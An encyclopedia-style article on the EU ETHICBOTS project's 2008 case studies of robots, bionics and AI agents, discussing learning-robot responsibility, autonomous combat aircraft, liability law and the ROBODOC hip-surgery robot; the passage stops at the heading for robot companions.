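# ETHICBOTS case studies on the ethics of robots, bionics and AI agents (2008)

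## The ETHICBOTS project and how it chose its cases, 2005 to 2008

ETHICBOTS was a European Union project that ran from 2005 to 2008 and studied the ethics of close contact between people and machines. Its name is short for "Emerging Technoethics of Human Interaction with Communication, Bionic and Robotic Systems". Techno-ethics was the project's term for the ethics of designing, making and using technology. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, the partners set out to study how human beings are joined to artificial systems through software agents (programs that act for a user, also called softbots), robots that share human surroundings, and bionic devices inside the body.

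The European Union funded ETHICBOTS through "Science and Society", a part of the Sixth Framework Programme, its main research fund of those years. Gill and Tamburrini (2008), in *Guest editorial*, describe the project as a two-year coordination action, though it ran into 2008. A coordination action pays for meetings, surveys and joint analysis, so the partners examined machines that they or others had built with other funds. Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science at the University of Naples Federico II, led engineers and philosophers from ten partner institutions. According to a biographical note on Tamburrini from ISODARCO, an international school on disarmament, ETHICBOTS was the European Commission's first project on the ethics of robotics. The subject was still new, as the first symposium on "roboethics" had met in Sanremo only in 2004.

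The partners' statement of objectives promised to shift attention "from limitation to encouragement, guidance, and promotion" of responsible research, a promise with obvious appeal to research funders. The project studied both a device that restores movement to a paralysed patient and an armed aircraft, and the promise suits the medical device better.

### From survey to case studies

The partners reported to the Commission in numbered documents called deliverables. Tamburrini (2005), in *ETHICBOTS*, set out the plan to survey emerging technologies, then pick case studies from the survey and analyse them. D1 was that survey, and Christaller, Mock and colleagues (2006), in *An approach to an ethically-driven survey*, described the partners' approach to it. Their co-authors included Gianmarco Veruggio, the engineer who coined the word "roboethics". D2 set out a method for finding and analysing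 ethical issues. D4 reviewed existing regulations as legal background, and Nagenborg, Capurro and colleagues (2008), in *Ethical Regulations on Robotics in Europe*, covered the same subject for the journal *AI & Society*.

The partners also shared their ideas with outsiders at ETHICBOTS's *International Workshop on Ethics of Human Interaction with Robotic, Bionic, and AI* (2006), held in Naples on 17 and 18 October. Gill and Tamburrini (2007) reported on it in *Workshop of the ETHICBOTS project*, written for a technology assessment journal.

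D5, the project's fifth deliverable, contains the case studies and runs to 192 pages. Its editors were Tamburrini, the information ethicist Rafael Capurro and the technology scholar Jutta Weber, and the project submitted it on 29 April 2008. Paderborn University's catalogue lists it as *Techno-Ethical Case-Studies in Robotics, Bionics, and Related AI Agent Technologies* (Weber, Capurro and colleagues, 2008). The catalogue names ten authors, but its list doesn't match the one printed in D5, which makes individual arguments harder to attribute. D5 was restricted, although copies later circulated online, and its contributors published much of its reasoning in journal articles.

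*Ethically Motivated Recommendations for EU Policies and Regulations concerning Robotics* (D6; Weber, Capurro and colleagues, 2008) moved from analysis to advice for EU policy-makers. It focused on robotics and treated bionics and software agents as technologies converging with robotics.

D5 also focuses mainly on robots. Five of its eight cases concern robots, two concern bionics, and one concerns software agents. The issues that the partners had named in their objectives and discussions probably explain each choice.

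| Case | Field | Likely reason for choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning robots | Robotics | Accountability for machines whose behaviour changes with experience |
| Unmanned combat air vehicles (UCAVs), armed aircraft flown remotely or autonomously | Robotics | Responsibility for the use of autonomous systems in war |
| Robot companions | Robotics | Emotional bonds between people and machines |
| Surgical robots | Robotics | Responsibility when a human and a robot carry out one task together |
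| A street-cleaning robot | Robotics | An autonomous machine at work among passers-by |
| Implants | Bionics | Bodily integrity, and the step from restoring abilities to enhancing them |
| Brain–computer interfaces (BCIs), which turn brain signals into commands or send signals to the brain | Bionics | Personal identity and autonomy when a device connects to the brain |
| Adaptive teaching software | Software agents | Programs that monitor a person and process personal data |

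### One analysis for three technologies

D5 analyses all eight cases together, though they include products as different as a combat aircraft and a teaching program, on the ground that robots, bionic systems and software agents all perceive, learn, reason and pursue goals. Dante Marino and Tamburrini had made a similar point in 2006. In an abstract reprinted in Capurro's *The Quest for Roboethics* (2011), they argue that robots and softbots combine learning with autonomy, reasoning and planning, and so can interact cognitively with people in ways that no other non-human system has. If they are right, the ethical problems come from these capacities more than from whether they are built into a vehicle, a server or an implant.

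Capurro (2009) also questioned whether a general ethics for every kind of robot and agent is possible, or even desirable. He had discussed the ideas in this paper, *Ethics and Robotics*, at project meetings. He saw the case for a general ethics, since softbots also affect the physical world and implants blur the line between person and device, which makes clear borders hard to draw. But he complained of a "sloppy usage of language" in AI and robotics, where researchers say that machines learn, experience and decide, and so credit them with intentions that nobody has shown them to have.

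The list of shared capacities in D5 is open to this complaint. A surgical robot that only transmits the movements of the surgeon's hands has no goal of its own, and a simple implant does not learn. Nagenborg and colleagues use the more modest and safer idea that a machine counts as autonomous when people delegate a task to it.

The concept of delegation applies to the aircraft, the street cleaner and the teaching program whether or not they can reason, and it directly raises the question of who is responsible for the task. It fits implants less well, because a person with an implant has not obviously handed a task to anything.

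### The method

D5 uses three selection criteria, called triaging categories, to judge how urgently a technology needs ethical study. Imminence is how soon people will meet the technology outside the laboratory. Novelty is whether it raises an ethical issue that existing rules do not settle. Social pervasiveness is how many people, and how much of ordinary life, it will affect.

Some famous topics were left out because they were not imminent. Nagenborg and colleagues mention David Levy's forecast that household robots will one day require a "robotic law" but set it aside as a matter for later decades. They assume that artificial entities are not persons and hold no rights. Capurro likewise saw no present need to ask whether robots are persons.

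The legal survey provides a baseline for judging which problems are new. European machinery law already required manufacturers to design out risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, so a robot with a faulty brake poses no new problem. Working beside robots does raise new safety questions, because older practice relied on keeping people and machines apart. Nagenborg and colleagues ask whether even the revised machinery directive of 2006 suits mixed teams of humans and machines.

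The criteria make more sense as separate reasons to consider a case than as requirements that every case must meet. Few Europeans would ever encounter a combat aircraft, for example, however novel it was. The cases also differ in scale, since "learning robots" is a whole class of machines and the street cleaner is a single design. ETICA, a later EU project on emerging information technologies, aimed for more uniformity. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, ETICA defined a technology as a high-level system, both social and technical, that could change how humans interact with the world. Its partners planned to grade and rank the ethical risks they found.

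D5 combines two approaches in its analysis. One is applied ethics, which the project understood as starting from the rights and duties of individuals. This approach is used to judge whether a particular use of a machine violates or supports somebody's rights, which are taken from the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, proclaimed in 2000. Capurro draws on the Charter's articles about dignity, bodily and mental integrity, liberty, personal data, the elderly and people with disabilities. From them he derives questions such as whether bionic implants may be used to enhance abilities or only to restore them.

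Protecting rights can also be a reason to use a machine. Nagenborg and colleagues give the example of camel racing in the Gulf, where robots replaced child jockeys. The United Nations Committee on the Rights of the Child welcomed the change in its observations on Qatar.

The Charter gave philosophers and engineers a common starting point without requiring them to agree on a moral theory first. It was weaker as law. Fundamental rights mainly restrain public authorities, and Nagenborg and colleagues cite a legal commentary that counts how far the Charter binds private parties among the hardest questions in the field. The Charter became legally binding only in December 2009, more than a year after D5, so in 2008 it served as a statement of shared values.

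Socio-ethics, the second approach, examines the social and cultural assumptions built into a technology. Capurro asks who develops robots and for whom, and who fits the standards embodied in devices such as AIBO, Sony's robot dog. This approach can reveal harms that looking only at individual rights would miss. For example, an implant that improves its owner's memory may wrong nobody, but Capurro imagines a society in which only an elite can afford such devices, or in which unemployed people must accept implants to get certain jobs.

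D5 then sorts the questions into levels:

- Ontological, about what kind of thing the machine is: does an autonomous system differ in kind from an ordinary machine?
- Epistemological, about what people can know: can the makers of a learning robot predict what it will do?
- Socio-cultural, about shared meanings: do people in different cultures mean the same by autonomy and dignity?
- Legal and economic, about rules and costs: who pays when the machine does damage?
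- Technology design, about choices during development: what follows if only engineers and computer scientists make them?

The levels depend on one another. If nobody can predict a robot's behaviour, for instance, a law that holds people liable for carelessness will be hard to apply. Design can also serve some of the purposes of law. Nagenborg and colleagues suggest that manufacturers, who must already build safety into machines, might have to build in privacy as well.

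Only some of the eight cases follow the levels, however. The cases had different authors, who did not all work in the same way. This makes them hard to compare, because if a case does not discuss economics, it may raise no economic problem, or its author may not have looked for one. A later EU project, SIENNA, was stricter. Its *Generalised methodology for ethical assessment of emerging technologies* prescribes seven steps, four to define and describe the subject and three for the ethical analysis.

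### When values conflict

Rights in the Charter can conflict. For example, a robot that watches an old man for falls protects his health but intrudes on his privacy. A method built on a list of rights needs some way to handle such conflicts, and D5 concedes that choosing the highest value in them is not always easy.

The legal survey by Nagenborg and colleagues discusses a February 2006 ruling in which the German constitutional court struck down a provision that let the state shoot down an aircraft about to be used as a weapon. The judges held that the state would be using the deaths of innocent passengers as a means to save others, and so treating the passengers as objects. Nagenborg and colleagues apply this reasoning to the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless the driver steers it towards one. They conclude that no law may lay down in principle that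 the few can be sacrificed for the many, or the many for the few.

This is a prohibition, and it settles little outside matters of life and death. The designer of a companion robot cannot use it to decide how much watching is too much. An appeal to dignity, which the Charter treats as the basis of all the other rights, doesn't settle the question either, because one side can invoke it to protect the old man's privacy and the other to keep him safe at home. Under the general test in Article 52 of the Charter, a limit on a right must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right and be proportionate to its aim. This test identifies what the parties need to argue about, but they still have to do the weighing themselves.

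Nagenborg and colleagues also propose meta-regulation, a framework within which developers and producers would control themselves, perhaps through an institution set up for the purpose. This would settle who examines a hard case, but not which value should take priority. Capurro ends by asking how to resolve a conflict between the individual's perspective and society's. If D2 or D4 had contained a ranking of values, D5 could have applied it. The concession in D5 suggests that its editors had no such ranking, and that each case's author had to weigh the values alone.

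## Responsibility for harm by learning robots and combat aircraft

Engineers use learning when they cannot specify in advance everything a robot will encounter. They cannot list every way a person may appear in front of a camera, for example, but a program can extract a rule for recognising people from thousands of labelled pictures. D5's case study of learning robots examines what makers can promise about such a rule and who is responsible for the damage when it fails. Matteo Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini made much of the same argument in their *AI & Society* article *Learning robots interacting with humans* (2008). They stressed that successful learning depends on background assumptions about the world, and that these assumptions remain conjectures.

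### What learning theory guarantees

The best-known guarantee comes from PAC learning (short for "probably approximately correct"), a theory that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Suppose that a robot must sort camera frames into those with a person and those without. Its makers choose a tolerable error rate, ε, and a tolerable chance, δ, that the training goes wrong. A class of rules is PAC-learnable if some efficient algorithm, given enough examples, finds with probability at least 1 − δ a rule that errs on at most a fraction ε of new cases. If there are N candidate rules, one of them exactly right, and the algorithm picks a rule that fits all its examples, then this many examples will do:

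(1/ε) × (ln N + ln(1/δ))

With a million candidates, and both ε and δ at 1%, the formula gives fewer than 1,850 examples, which is a modest number.

The theory's guarantee holds only if the new cases come from the same probability distribution as the training examples. A robot might reach an error rate of 1% in a warehouse and then go to work in a street, where a tenth of the frames show something the warehouse never contained, such as a child crouching in the rain. The theory guarantees nothing about those frames. In the worst case the robot gets all of them wrong, and its overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 10%, or 10.9%. More warehouse pictures could reduce only the 1%, and tests in the warehouse would not reveal the problem. If the robot keeps learning after delivery, the rule it follows in the street also differs from the one its makers tested.

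D5 also claims, too broadly, that disjunctions of two conjunctions, such as "stop if the object is moving and warm, or upright and close", are not PAC-learnable. Leonard Pitt and Valiant proved a hardness result about these rules in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* (1988), but it applies only when the learner must state its answer in that same form. It also assumes that RP ≠ NP, roughly that fast randomised algorithms cannot solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

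A learner can avoid this difficulty if it may express the rule in another form. The rule above is equivalent to four conditions that must all hold: moving or upright, moving or close, warm or upright, warm or close. An algorithm can start with every pair of features (and their negations), remove each pair that fails on some example where the robot should stop, and keep the rest. The number of pairs grows only with the square of the number of features, so the method is efficient. The robot's makers should worry much more about conditions on the street than about the logical form of the rule.

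Even a valid guarantee on the error rate ε may not measure the risk of harm, because ε counts all errors equally. A false negative, such as failing to detect a person in front of the robot, can kill, while a false alarm usually just makes the robot stop unnecessarily. In an invented example of 1,000 frames, 100 contain a person and 900 do not. Sensitivity is the share of the 100 frames in which the robot detects the person, and specificity is the share of the 900 in which it correctly detects no one.

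| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Misses | False alarms | Total errors | Cost if a miss counts 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.98 | 10 | 18 | 28 | 1,018 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1 | 90 | 91 | 190 |

Setting A makes less than a third as many errors as B, but B is far better if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The two are equally good if a miss is eight times as bad. The better setting also depends on how often people appear in the surroundings. If half of the 1,000 frames show a person, A makes 60 errors and B makes 55, so B is better even if all errors are equally bad.

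The ranking can also reverse when the robot's purpose changes. If the robot is a weapon that looks for enemy fighters, a false alarm marks a bystander as a target, and setting B would do that 90 times. Somebody has to decide how serious each kind of error is, because a learning algorithm cannot, and that person can be asked to defend the decision.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, a philosopher who had worked as a programmer, drew a more radical conclusion from the unpredictability of learning machines. His argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004) runs roughly as follows:

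1. It is just to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person has enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to act otherwise.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. The manufacturer specifies how it behaves, and the operator takes over responsibility by using it as specified.
3. A learning machine changes its own behaviour through experience, so neither manufacturer nor operator can fully predict or control it.
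4. For some of the harm that such machines cause, therefore, nobody has enough control to be justly responsible.

Society must then either give up these machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or live with a gap in responsibility that its usual concepts cannot close.

D5 rejects the first premise for liability, which it also calls objective responsibility. Liability is a duty to compensate that can hold without blame or direct control. Parents pay for damage their children cause, and factory owners for damage their workers cause, though neither controls the other's every movement. Society could likewise decide who pays for damage caused by learning robots, for instance those who profit from them. The same reasoning would apply to a robot companion that adapts to its owner, since a visitor it injures needs compensation whether or not anyone could have foreseen what the robot had learned.

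The factory owner is a better example than the parent. In Germany and Italy, parents can escape liability by proving that they supervised the child properly or could not have prevented the harm, so the law still takes some account of their control.

Nagenborg and colleagues propose something close to this parental model. The keeper of a learning robot would have to prove their innocence, for example by showing that they followed the operating instructions, and responsibility would then pass to the producer. They also compare robots with dogs, whose keepers in Germany can be responsible if a badly supervised dog startles a driver and causes a road accident. The comparison includes indirect harm, which a rule about collisions would miss. But it is hard to say what proper supervision means for a robot that the keeper bought to work unsupervised.

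Nagenborg and colleagues base the makers' responsibility on professional ethics. The code of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers commits members to accept responsibility for making decisions consistent with public safety, and an engineer who denied responsibility for a product because it was complex would break that commitment. This is a good reason for engineers to accept responsibility, though it doesn't show that they could have prevented a particular accident.

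D5 recommends assessing a robot's risks in context, taking into account where it will work and the people it will meet. It urges caution about learning robots in open spaces and on battlefields, where surroundings differ most from any training set. It also recommends a black box recorder like those in aircraft. Under the self-regulation that Nagenborg and colleagues favour, the industry's own institution could examine the recordings after an accident. The recordings would help to establish what the robot sensed and did, but if it acted on a learned rule, the reason for its action may still be unclear.

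### Combat aircraft

The UCAV case study covers both remotely flown aircraft and aircraft that would choose targets themselves, a difference that D5's list of strikes can obscure. One entry appears to give 2006 as the date of an American strike in Yemen that took place on 3 November 2002, when a missile from a CIA Predator killed six men in a car, among them Qaed Salim Sinan al-Harethi, a suspected al-Qaeda leader. The correct date puts targeted killing by drone at the start of the period rather than near its end. People controlled the Predator remotely, chose the target and fired, so the strike raises questions about killing at a distance and outside a battlefield rather than about machines making the decision.

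In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow starts from the principle that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He then asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon, such as a combat aircraft, did something that would otherwise be a war crime. He argues that the programmers may have warned of the risk, and that blaming them for what a truly autonomous machine does would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care. The commanding officer does not determine what the machine attacks, and the machine cannot be punished because it cannot suffer. Since he finds no one who can be held responsible, Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

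D5 likewise denies that the programmer, the machine or the officer is responsible. A common defence of these weapons is that robots might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, for example, has argued this on the grounds that robots need not shoot first to protect themselves. Sparrow could accept this and still object, because his argument does not depend on how many civilians die.

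The other concerns in D5 also apply to remotely flown aircraft. One is that an enemy might take over the aircraft or its data link by hacking. In December 2009 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that militants in Iraq had used cheap software to intercept video from American drones, though they had not gained control of any. The obvious protection against an insecure or jammed link is an aircraft that needs no link, but such an aircraft makes the problem of responsibility worse.

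The other worry in D5 is that governments will go to war more easily if they risk no pilots. This is plausible, but it applies equally to cruise missiles. Bradley Strawser replied in *Moral Predators* (2010) that commanders have a duty not to expose their own soldiers to unnecessary risk. But that duty concerns how to fight a war that is already justified, so it doesn't address the worry that there will be more unjustified wars.

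### Compensation and blame for killing

The two case studies' seemingly contradictory conclusions are compatible if compensation and blame for killing are different questions. D5 holds that someone can still answer for victims' losses when control over a learning robot is lacking, but for combat aircraft it rejects every candidate for responsibility. A state whose aircraft kills a family can pay the survivors, and under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions a party to a conflict may have to compensate for violations by its forces. Such a payment does not settle who, if anyone, did wrong in killing them.

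This reading makes D5 defensible, but only as a reply to Matthias on liability. He also denied moral responsibility, which D5 does not address. If a street robot runs over a child, the parents may receive money from an insurer and still want to know whether anyone deserves blame.

D5 also dismisses the officer's responsibility too quickly. Someone who releases a weapon into a crowded town, knowing that nobody can predict what it will attack, has already done something seriously wrong. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich challenges the assumption that commanders lack control over whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm, and argues that being in command can make them morally responsible for it. But the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, so a reckless officer might deserve blame and still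 escape conviction.

The harder case is an officer who tests the weapon carefully, uses it in suitable surroundings and still kills civilians. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue in *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023) that such harm may be blameless, and that where it is not, designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. On their view, people should worry instead about a "control gap", where a machine's risks exceed what is morally acceptable. Their view fits D5's advice on contextual risk assessment better than Sparrow's argument does. Ordinary weapons also cause blameless deaths, as when a soldier fires at a lawful target and hits someone nobody could have seen. Sparrow therefore needs to explain why the same kind of death should rule out an autonomous weapon altogether.

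In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility (the duty to prevent harm). A black box recorder could help with public accountability, for example, without making anyone culpable. John Danaher had argued in *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016) that people want to punish someone for a serious harm, and may pick a scapegoat if no one deserves punishment.

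Giving up control is not always a fault. Nagenborg and colleagues mention American rulings of 1975 and 1981 under which a pilot who fails to use the autopilot in a crisis may be negligent. If a machine could someday distinguish civilians from combatants more reliably than people do, an officer might be blamed for not using it.

### Liability and logging in EU law

In 2008, Europe already had no-fault liability for defective products under a 1985 directive. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, replaces it. According to the European Parliament's summary, "product" now includes software. The law firm Covington (2025) explains that manufacturers remain liable regardless of fault and that victims can also claim for psychological harm. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether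 it is defective.

The new rules apply from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to adapt their laws. The original text covered products placed on the market "after 9 December", but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to after 8 December. Older products stay under the previous rules unless a substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones (Product Law Perspective, 2026). A recital of the directive says that continuous learning can count as such a modification, so a robot sold in 2025 might come under the new rules because of what it learns later.

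The directive stops short of the liability without control described in D5, because the victim must still prove a defect, although courts may presume one when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive also keeps a defence for manufacturers if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge, though member states may restrict it. This defence might not cover Matthias's unpredictable machine. Makers know in general that learned rules fail in unfamiliar surroundings, so a court could reasonably hold that this risk was discoverable even if the particular accident was not.

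In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion AI Liability Directive to help victims who sue over somebody's fault. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that the fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal. As Taylor Wessing's *New product liability risks for AI products* points out, the withdrawal makes it more important that the Product Liability Directive covers AI. It also leaves claims against a robot's careless user, rather than its manufacturer, mostly to national law.

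The EU's AI Act of 2024 is meant to prevent harm. It bans a few practices, places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, requires openness about certain others, such as chatbots, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, and the system must automatically record events in logs, which providers and professional users generally have to keep for at least six months. This logging duty comes close to D5's black box, but it does not yet apply. According to the *National Law Review*'s *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it will not require a recorder in a combat aircraft.

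### Arms control after D5

D5 based its arms control proposal for combat aircraft on the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which capped the numbers of tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals. The treaty's definition of a combat aircraft does not mention a pilot, which gave a reasonable basis for counting UCAVs. But the treaty was already in trouble when the project submitted D5, because Russia had suspended its participation four months earlier, in December 2007. Russia withdrew completely in November 2023, and the NATO members that belonged to the treaty suspended it in response. Even with full participation, the cap would have limited how many armed drones a state could own, but not whether any of them could choose its own targets.

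Since 2014 states have discussed that question under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its review conference of November 2026 was supposed to move from discussion to negotiation. Halfway through the conference week, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and no commitment to binding rules. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision.

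Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording weakened overnight. At about two in the morning, the draft still referred to negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone, reportedly because Russia objected to both. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and parts of this account come from closed meetings. But ABC News confirms the outcome and reports that activists blamed both Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

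Løvold concludes that states which want rules must now pursue them elsewhere. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did this when they left the same forum and concluded their own treaties in 1997 and 2008. Neither Russia nor the United States joined those treaties. If they also stayed out of a ban on autonomous weapons, two of the leading developers would be free to continue.

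## Robots in surgery, care and city streets

ROBODOC cut bone along a path that a surgeon had approved, and it did not learn. Its cuts were usually accurate, but many patients later blamed it for lasting injuries. D5 discusses the case at length because hospitals used the machine on thousands of people before anyone had shown that it helped them.

### How ROBODOC worked

In a hip replacement, the surgeon drives the stem of an artificial joint into the thigh bone (femur). Without cement, bone has to grow onto the stem to hold it, so gaps between the two matter. Surgeons working by hand shape the cavity with a broach, a toothed tool that they hammer in. This can leave gaps or crack the bone. In an article from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), William Bargar, a surgeon who helped develop ROBODOC, explained his hypothesis that patients would do better if surgery were more precise.

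In the first version, a surgeon put three locating pins into the patient's femur before a CT scan. The surgeon then chose an implant on a planning computer called ORTHODOC and positioned it in the image of the bone. In the operating theatre, a rigid holder kept the leg still while the robot found the pins, matched the scan to the femur and milled the cavity. Milling took about 20 minutes, according to the historian Caetano (2008). The surgeon then inserted the implant and closed the wound. ECRI's *Product Review* (2014) notes that the surgeon could pause or stop the robot but could not physically control its movements. A later version used no pins and located the bone from points on its surface.

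ROBODOC was an adapted industrial arm that weighed 300 kilograms and cost over a million Deutschmarks. Caetano da Rosa estimates in *Robodoc* (2007) that about 10,000 patients in Germany had a ROBODOC operation between 1994 and 2004.

### Better fit, damaged muscles

D5's best evidence is an American study of 120 patients, which Bargar and two Frankfurt surgeons published in 1998. Operations with ROBODOC took 258 minutes, compared with 122 for conventional surgery, and patients lost 1,189 mL of blood, compared with 644. But the implants fitted better with ROBODOC, and no femurs cracked, compared with three in the conventional group.

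The difference in cracks could easily be luck. A later review of randomised trials, *Clinical, functional, and radiological outcomes of robotic assisted versus conventional total hip arthroplasty*, lists 69 hips in the robotic group and 65 in the conventional group. With groups of that size, all three cracks would occur in the conventional group about one time in nine even if the robot made no difference. Luck is a much less likely explanation for the extra time and blood loss.

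D5 also repeats a surgeon's figure of a 25% error rate, taken from a media report, and claims by the patients' lawyer. Both deserve much less weight. The surgeon's figure has no comparison group, and an "error" might be anything from an interrupted operation to a permanent injury. The lawyer represents injured patients, and so mostly sees cases that went wrong.

Malpractice complaints can also understate a surgical robot's risks, because a robot can make ordinary complications more common without causing a new kind. *Konsequenzen des Evidenzberichts und der Einzelfallbewertung der Methode Robodoc®* (2005), an assessment for the German health insurers, examined 44 malpractice allegations and found the usual complications of hip implants, such as nerve damage and dislocation, with no sign of any specific to the robot. It also found no proof of benefit in the published studies and some indications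 of higher complication rates.

D5's discussion of ROBODOC leaves out the trial that would have helped its argument most. Honl, Dierk and colleagues (2003) randomly assigned 154 patients to robotic or manual surgery. In 13 of the 74 robotic operations, the system failed and the surgeons had to finish by hand. The robot improved leg length and the angle of the stem. Patients in the robotic group had better scores after one year, but the scores no longer differed after two. Of the 61 patients whose robotic operation went to plan, 11 had a dislocated hip, compared with 3 of 80 in the manual group. Eight of the 61 needed further surgery for repeated dislocation and a pronounced limp.

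This comparison leaves out the 13 failed attempts, which weakens the randomisation. Even if none of those 13 patients had a dislocation, the rate among all 74 would be 15%, about four times the rate after manual surgery. During every repeat operation, surgeons found a torn tendon of the gluteus medius, a muscle that keeps the pelvis level when a person walks. Honl and colleagues thought muscle damage had caused the extra dislocations.

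These results fit D5's claim that doctors had measured the implant's fit and overlooked the muscles. Siebel and Käfer (2005), in *Klinisches Outcome nach Roboter-assistierter versus konventionell implantierter Hüftendoprothetik*, show how doctors could miss such damage. They compared 36 operations using CASPAR, a similar robot, with 35 conventional ones. On the Harris hip score, a standard 100-point scale for pain and function, the groups ended at 86 and 88, and their improvement did not differ significantly. But the muscles that move the leg outwards had 76% of the strength of the other side after robotic surgery and 94% after conventional surgery. Siebel and Käfer had suspected a problem because the robot needed a wider opening and the leg held in an extreme position.

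Bach, Winter and colleagues (2002), in *No functional impairment after Robodoc total hip arthroplasty*, found no such difference when they analysed the gait of 25 ROBODOC patients and 25 conventional patients six months after surgery. Groups this small could hide a moderate effect. The surgeon's route to the joint may also matter, because surgeons in the American study went in from behind, while those in the trial by Honl and colleagues went in from the front and side, which puts the gluteus medius at greater risk. The robot may therefore have made hip replacement more dangerous with one approach but not with all of them.

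### What patients had to be told

The leading German case concerned a woman who had a ROBODOC operation in September 1995. The operation lasted five and a half hours and placed the implant exactly, but it left her with nerve damage that impaired her leg and foot. Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, decided her claim in June 2006 (*Urteil VI ZR 323/04*). The judges accepted that using ROBODOC was not in itself malpractice. They also held that doctors who use a new method must tell the patient clearly that it may have unknown risks, and that her doctors had failed to do so.

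She still lost the case. Her doctors had warned her that conventional surgery could cause nerve damage, and she had consented knowing of that risk. The court saw no need to decide whether they should also have warned her that a longer operation might make such damage more likely. The first study before the court to show more nerve damage with ROBODOC was from 2003, eight years after her operation.

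The result is hard on patients, because someone who would have refused the robot after a proper warning gets no compensation if the injury is of a known kind, even if the new method made it more likely. In May 2007, in a case about a spinal catheter, the same court put more of the burden on doctors by requiring anyone who uses an unorthodox treatment to take special care in comparing its likely benefits and harms with those of the standard treatment.

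Buchner (2006), in *Der Einsatz neuer medizinischer Behandlungsmethoden*, asked whether risky new methods should be handled by informing patients or by imposing controls beforehand. ROBODOC is a good argument for controls, because patients cannot weigh a risk that nobody has measured and learn very little from a warning about "unknown risks".

### Trials "as in the USA"

D5 calls for compulsory long-term randomised trials "as in the USA". Caetano da Rosa explains that the FDA did not at first permit ROBODOC in the United States because it wanted extensive studies in people, while German law let hospitals use a new device without a series of clinical tests.

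American law had no general requirement of the kind D5 describes. Devices in the highest risk class usually need full approval backed by clinical evidence. For most moderate-risk devices, the manufacturer only has to show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, often without any clinical trial. The FDA cleared ROBODOC by this easier route on 6 August 2008, just over three months after the project submitted D5. Integrated Surgical Systems' *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness* (2008) lists among the comparison devices the da Vinci robot, which transmits a surgeon's movements and follows no plan made before the operation.

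The manufacturer submitted two American clinical trials, so the FDA had far more evidence than German hospitals had in 1994. The main clinical result in both trials was that patients had equivalent Harris hip scores after robotic and manual surgery. In the CASPAR study, that score barely differed between the groups, even though muscle strength differed a great deal. Compulsory trials would therefore solve D5's problem only if regulators also required the right measurements, such as muscle strength, dislocations and repeat surgery.

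Longer studies have found better results for the robot, though not enough to prove its worth. Nakamura, Sugano and colleagues followed 130 patients for at least five years in *A Comparison between Robotic-assisted and Manual Implantation of Cementless Total Hip Arthroplasty* (2010). The robotic group had slightly better clinical scores early on, but this advantage had disappeared by the fifth year. In *Fourteen Year Follow-Up of Randomized Clinical Trials of Active Robotic-Assisted Total Hip Arthroplasty* (2018), Bargar and colleagues reported that no stem had come loose in either group, so the better fit had not produced the longer-lasting implants that surgeons had hoped for.

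Many newer robots leave the surgeon holding the tool and only restrict where it can cut, so ROBODOC's record isn't enough to judge whether they are worthwhile. In *Asia-Pacific expert consensus on robotic-assisted hip and knee arthroplasty* (2026), a panel of specialists concluded, by 77% to 21%, that current evidence does not show significantly better short-term outcomes for robotic hip replacement. ISRCTN's *Robotic Arthroplasty* describes RACER-Hip, a British randomised trial set up to test both clinical benefit and cost.

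In Europe, the Medical Device Regulation has applied since 26 May 2021, with long transition periods for older products. It requires stronger clinical evidence, makes it harder for manufacturers to rely on data from a similar device, and requires them to keep collecting evidence after sale. The legal commentary *Haftung bei Neulandmethode* (2022) explains that implants and class III devices, the highest risk class, in principle need a clinical investigation, as they already did under the older German law. This rule covers a hip stem but not the robot that mills the bone for it, because the robot is not an implant and surgical robots usually fall into class IIb. Even where the regulation requires a clinical investigation, it need not be randomised or last for years, so Europe still doesn't have the rule that D5 called for.

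### Robot companions

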